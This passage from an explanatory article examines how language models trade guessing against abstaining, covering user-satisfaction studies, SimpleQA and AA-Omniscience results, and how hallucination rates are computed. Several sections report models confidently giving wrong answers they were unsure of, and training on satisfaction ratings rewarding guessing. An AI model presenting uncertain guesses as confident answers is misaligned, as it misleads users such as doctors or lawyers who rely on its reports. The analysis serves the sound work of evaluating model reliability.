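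Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, and least with abstentions. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they had some doubt about them but still preferred them to abstentions. Average satisfaction with unexplained abstentions was about 1.2. Adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised this to 1.9 when the system abstained twice, but made no significant difference when it abstained four times.

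But participants' overall ratings of the system, which included whether they intended to use it again, did not differ significantly between the groups, although people with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave 0.4 points more to the system that always answered. The overall result is only weak evidence against the prediction that users would leave, because the system abstained on at most 22% of the questions, the session lasted about 17 minutes, and participants had no stake in the answers.

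The experiment also left out the main benefit of abstaining, which is withholding more false answers than correct ones. Nahar and colleagues replaced equal numbers of correct and false answers with abstentions, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. Participants correctly did not rate the abstaining system's answers as more accurate. A model that mostly withholds its errors might earn more trust, but the experiment did not test this.

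Live Science's other objection is that estimating uncertainty takes more computation, because the model has to compare several possible responses. That is true of methods that sample repeatedly for every user. Models trained with a three-way reward or RLCR can abstain or state their confidence in a single response, so most of the extra computation occurs during training.

The satisfaction ratings are a bigger problem for training than for use. Nahar and colleagues warn that a developer who treats such ratings as preference data would teach the model to guess. Doctors or lawyers who use a model at work may be better served when it abstains, even if they find that annoying.

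The hedges that models add without special training are not very informative, so hedged answers are a weaker compromise than they might seem. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged ones were still wrong 40% of the time.

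## How do deployed models trade guessing against abstaining?

Developers of commercial models publish little about their training rewards, but outsiders can observe how often the finished models answer, abstain and make errors. In OpenAI's September 2025 announcement of their paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
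|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 52% | 26% |

The newer model's share of correct answers was 2 percentage points lower than the older model's, and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. The older model is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a correct answer does good. The same researchers' 2026 paper reports 63% abstention for GPT-5-mini, which is apparently the newer model under another name. If so, abstention rates can differ by ten points between two runs of the same test.

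Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that they might be using their reasoning to identify questions they couldn't answer. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, answered almost every question.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts the original SimpleQA questions down to 1,000 and corrects wrong labels. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracies of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on this set. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the other 28% of questions Gemini 3 Pro answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, *SimpleQA Verified* also gives an F1 score of 55.6, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. This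 score and the 54.5% accuracy imply that it attempted about 96% of the questions.

### A benchmark that deducts points for errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that measures both guessing and abstaining (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources, and the team kept those that were hard for current models and had one short, exact answer. Models answer without search or other tools.

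A grading model classifies each response as correct (1 point), partly correct (0), wrong (−1) or an abstention (0). The tested model's score is its average points multiplied by 100. For example, the heating value of a certain kind of coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A response that disclaims knowledge and then offers two possible names counts as an abstention, so hedged guesses earn 0.

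The team instructs each model to abstain rather than give a wrong answer. The prompt doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, so a model can't infer from it that answering raises its expected score only when its confidence is above 50%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, with an unusual denominator:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{abstained}}$$

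The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%.

Of the 36 models in the 2025 paper, only three scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. That result depends partly on the team's choice of hard questions, and doesn't mean that most models give more wrong answers than right ones in ordinary use. It also depends on the penalty for errors. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point, which would have raised GPT-5's score from −10 to about 14 and the score of the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, from 5 to about 20.

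### More accurate models that make more errors

The table compares six models. The first four rows are from November 2025. The last two are from the start of November 2026, after Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Some figures are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
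| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus but gave many more wrong answers. Fable 5.1 and Carbon differ in the same way in the standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, where Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model and Carbon the highest score. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. At the quiz player's penalty of 1, Carbon scores 54 points per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 scores 46. At the nurse's penalty of 9, Carbon still scores about 17, while Fable 5.1 scores −130. Carbon would therefore be worth using even at the nurse's penalty if questions about doses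 were like those in this test.

But a low hallucination rate isn't enough for a good score. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower rate than Gemini 3 Pro but still gave more wrong answers than right ones, because its factual knowledge was so limited.

The developers' rankings have changed quickly. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's high rankings mainly to accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro then took first place through accuracy, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* noted that its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor's. Google's higher accuracy on SimpleQA Verified therefore did not come with its model abstaining more readily, at least on the Artificial Analysis benchmark.

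By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was leading, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. It ranked only 15th on hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. In November Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% and 11%. Anthropic and Google had roughly swapped places within a year. Argon's caution had a drawback, because its score was no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so it answered at most 48% of the questions correctly.

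More capable models don't consistently abstain more. In March 2026 xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record low hallucination rate of 22%, although The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that it was well behind the leaders in general ability. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues explain that a small model may even have an advantage, because a model with no ability in Māori can simply abstain on a question in that language, while one with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

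### A rising rate with few extra errors

If a model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among its wrong answers and abstentions, the rate can rise even when the model makes no new errors. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20, which gives a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it had abstained on, it has 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions, and its rate rises to 67%.

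The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8, because it answers more often when uncertain. Its score still rose by 7 points. If Opus 4.8 got between 40% and 55% of the questions right, these figures imply that correct answers rose by 9 or 10 points and wrong ones by only 2 or 3. But in its own tests, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

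The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was closer to a pure increase in willingness to guess. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers therefore rose by 1.8 points, from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Correct answers rose by the same amount, and the score stayed level. Fable 5 was the better model for users who mind a wrong answer more than they value a correct one.

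Anthropic saw the same pattern when it ran the public part of the benchmark itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for the new model reports results for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Its score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The two sets of tests give different scores, though. Anthropic's score of 0.57 is equivalent to 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale, where Fable 5.1 scored about 43 at the time. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap, since Artificial Analysis found that models score almost the same on the public and private questions. The gap may come from different settings or graders, or from Fable's safeguards, which pass some questions to other models.

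GPT-6 Astra is a clearer case of improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The rate's denominator is the number of questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Higher accuracy makes that number smaller, which can't explain a lower rate, so wrong answers must have roughly halved as a share of all questions.

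### Two hallucination rates for one model

OpenAI reported a far lower hallucination rate for Astra than 51%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement. The early copies listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. OpenAI changed these to 2% and 9.4% later on launch day, and went on revising them. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance. The launch-day revision increased Astra's apparent advantage over Sol from about threefold to nearly fivefold.

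Rates of 2% and 51% need not contradict each other. Artificial Analysis uses hard questions and leaves the ones the model gets right out of its denominator, so its figure will usually be much higher than a rate over ordinary responses. Comparing either figure with a rate from another test requires knowing the questions and the denominator behind each.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for hallucination using ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, especially at settings with little reasoning. The conversations are closer to real use than quiz questions, but the two measures don't show whether a model knows more, abstains more or writes less, any of which would lower its error rate.

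The word "hallucination" covers misrepresenting the contents of files or users' messages as well as getting facts wrong. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than earlier models to misrepresent such content, even though it gave more wrong answers to factual questions than Mythos 5. A claim that a new model hallucinates less could therefore refer to either kind of error.

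### What the laboratories say about training

OpenAI's guidance ranks abstaining above a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues call abstaining part of humility, one of the company's core values. They also cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which states that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI trains the model on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec. These statements make it likely that OpenAI trains against confident errors in some way, but they don't show whether it uses a numerical penalty, preference pairs or examples to imitate, or how large any penalty is.

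Anthropic describes its training more generally. After pretraining, it fine-tunes Claude to behave in line with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic doesn't mention a reward for abstaining in its account of this stage in the Fable 5.1 system card.

Mashable asked Google why its system cards for Gemini lacked data on hallucination. A spokesperson replied that Google aims to train models to give objective, direct responses without flattery, and that improving factuality is an ongoing scientific effort. A penalty for wrong answers might explain the Gemini 4 models' low hallucination rates, but we can't tell from this reply whether Google uses one or how its rewards treat abstention.

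At least one public ranking now gives developers some reason to reduce guessing, regardless of what they reward in training, unlike the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. If the index combines the two rates directly, Carbon gets about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4.

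The hallucination rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so a model can lose points overall by learning more. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all from those on which it now abstains, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise.

### Why the scores don't identify the reward

A new commercial model usually differs from its predecessor in many ways at once. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Astra's errors on AA-Omniscience halved, which could be due to a new penalty, better examples of abstention, or better-calibrated confidence.

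GPT-5-mini was about as accurate as o4-mini when told to guess, so the two differ mainly in how readily they answer. Training on preference pairs, training on relabelled examples and training with a three-way reward can all change how readily a model answers, and the finished model's answers don't show which of these methods OpenAI used.

Another complication is that the AA-Omniscience prompt includes an invitation to abstain, so a model that follows instructions more closely may abstain more often even if its training never penalised wrong answers. The effect can be large; Zong and colleagues cut errors with a prompt alone.

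Fable 5's published results partly reflect another model's training, because its safeguards sent 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to the older Opus 4.8. Scores for the same model can also change over time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 53% in November 2025 and 56% on Artificial Analysis' page the following March. Jackson and colleagues had found almost no variation when they repeated the test, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

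To measure the effect of a penalty, a laboratory would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in the reward and test both with the same prompts, as Wei and colleagues did with small open models.
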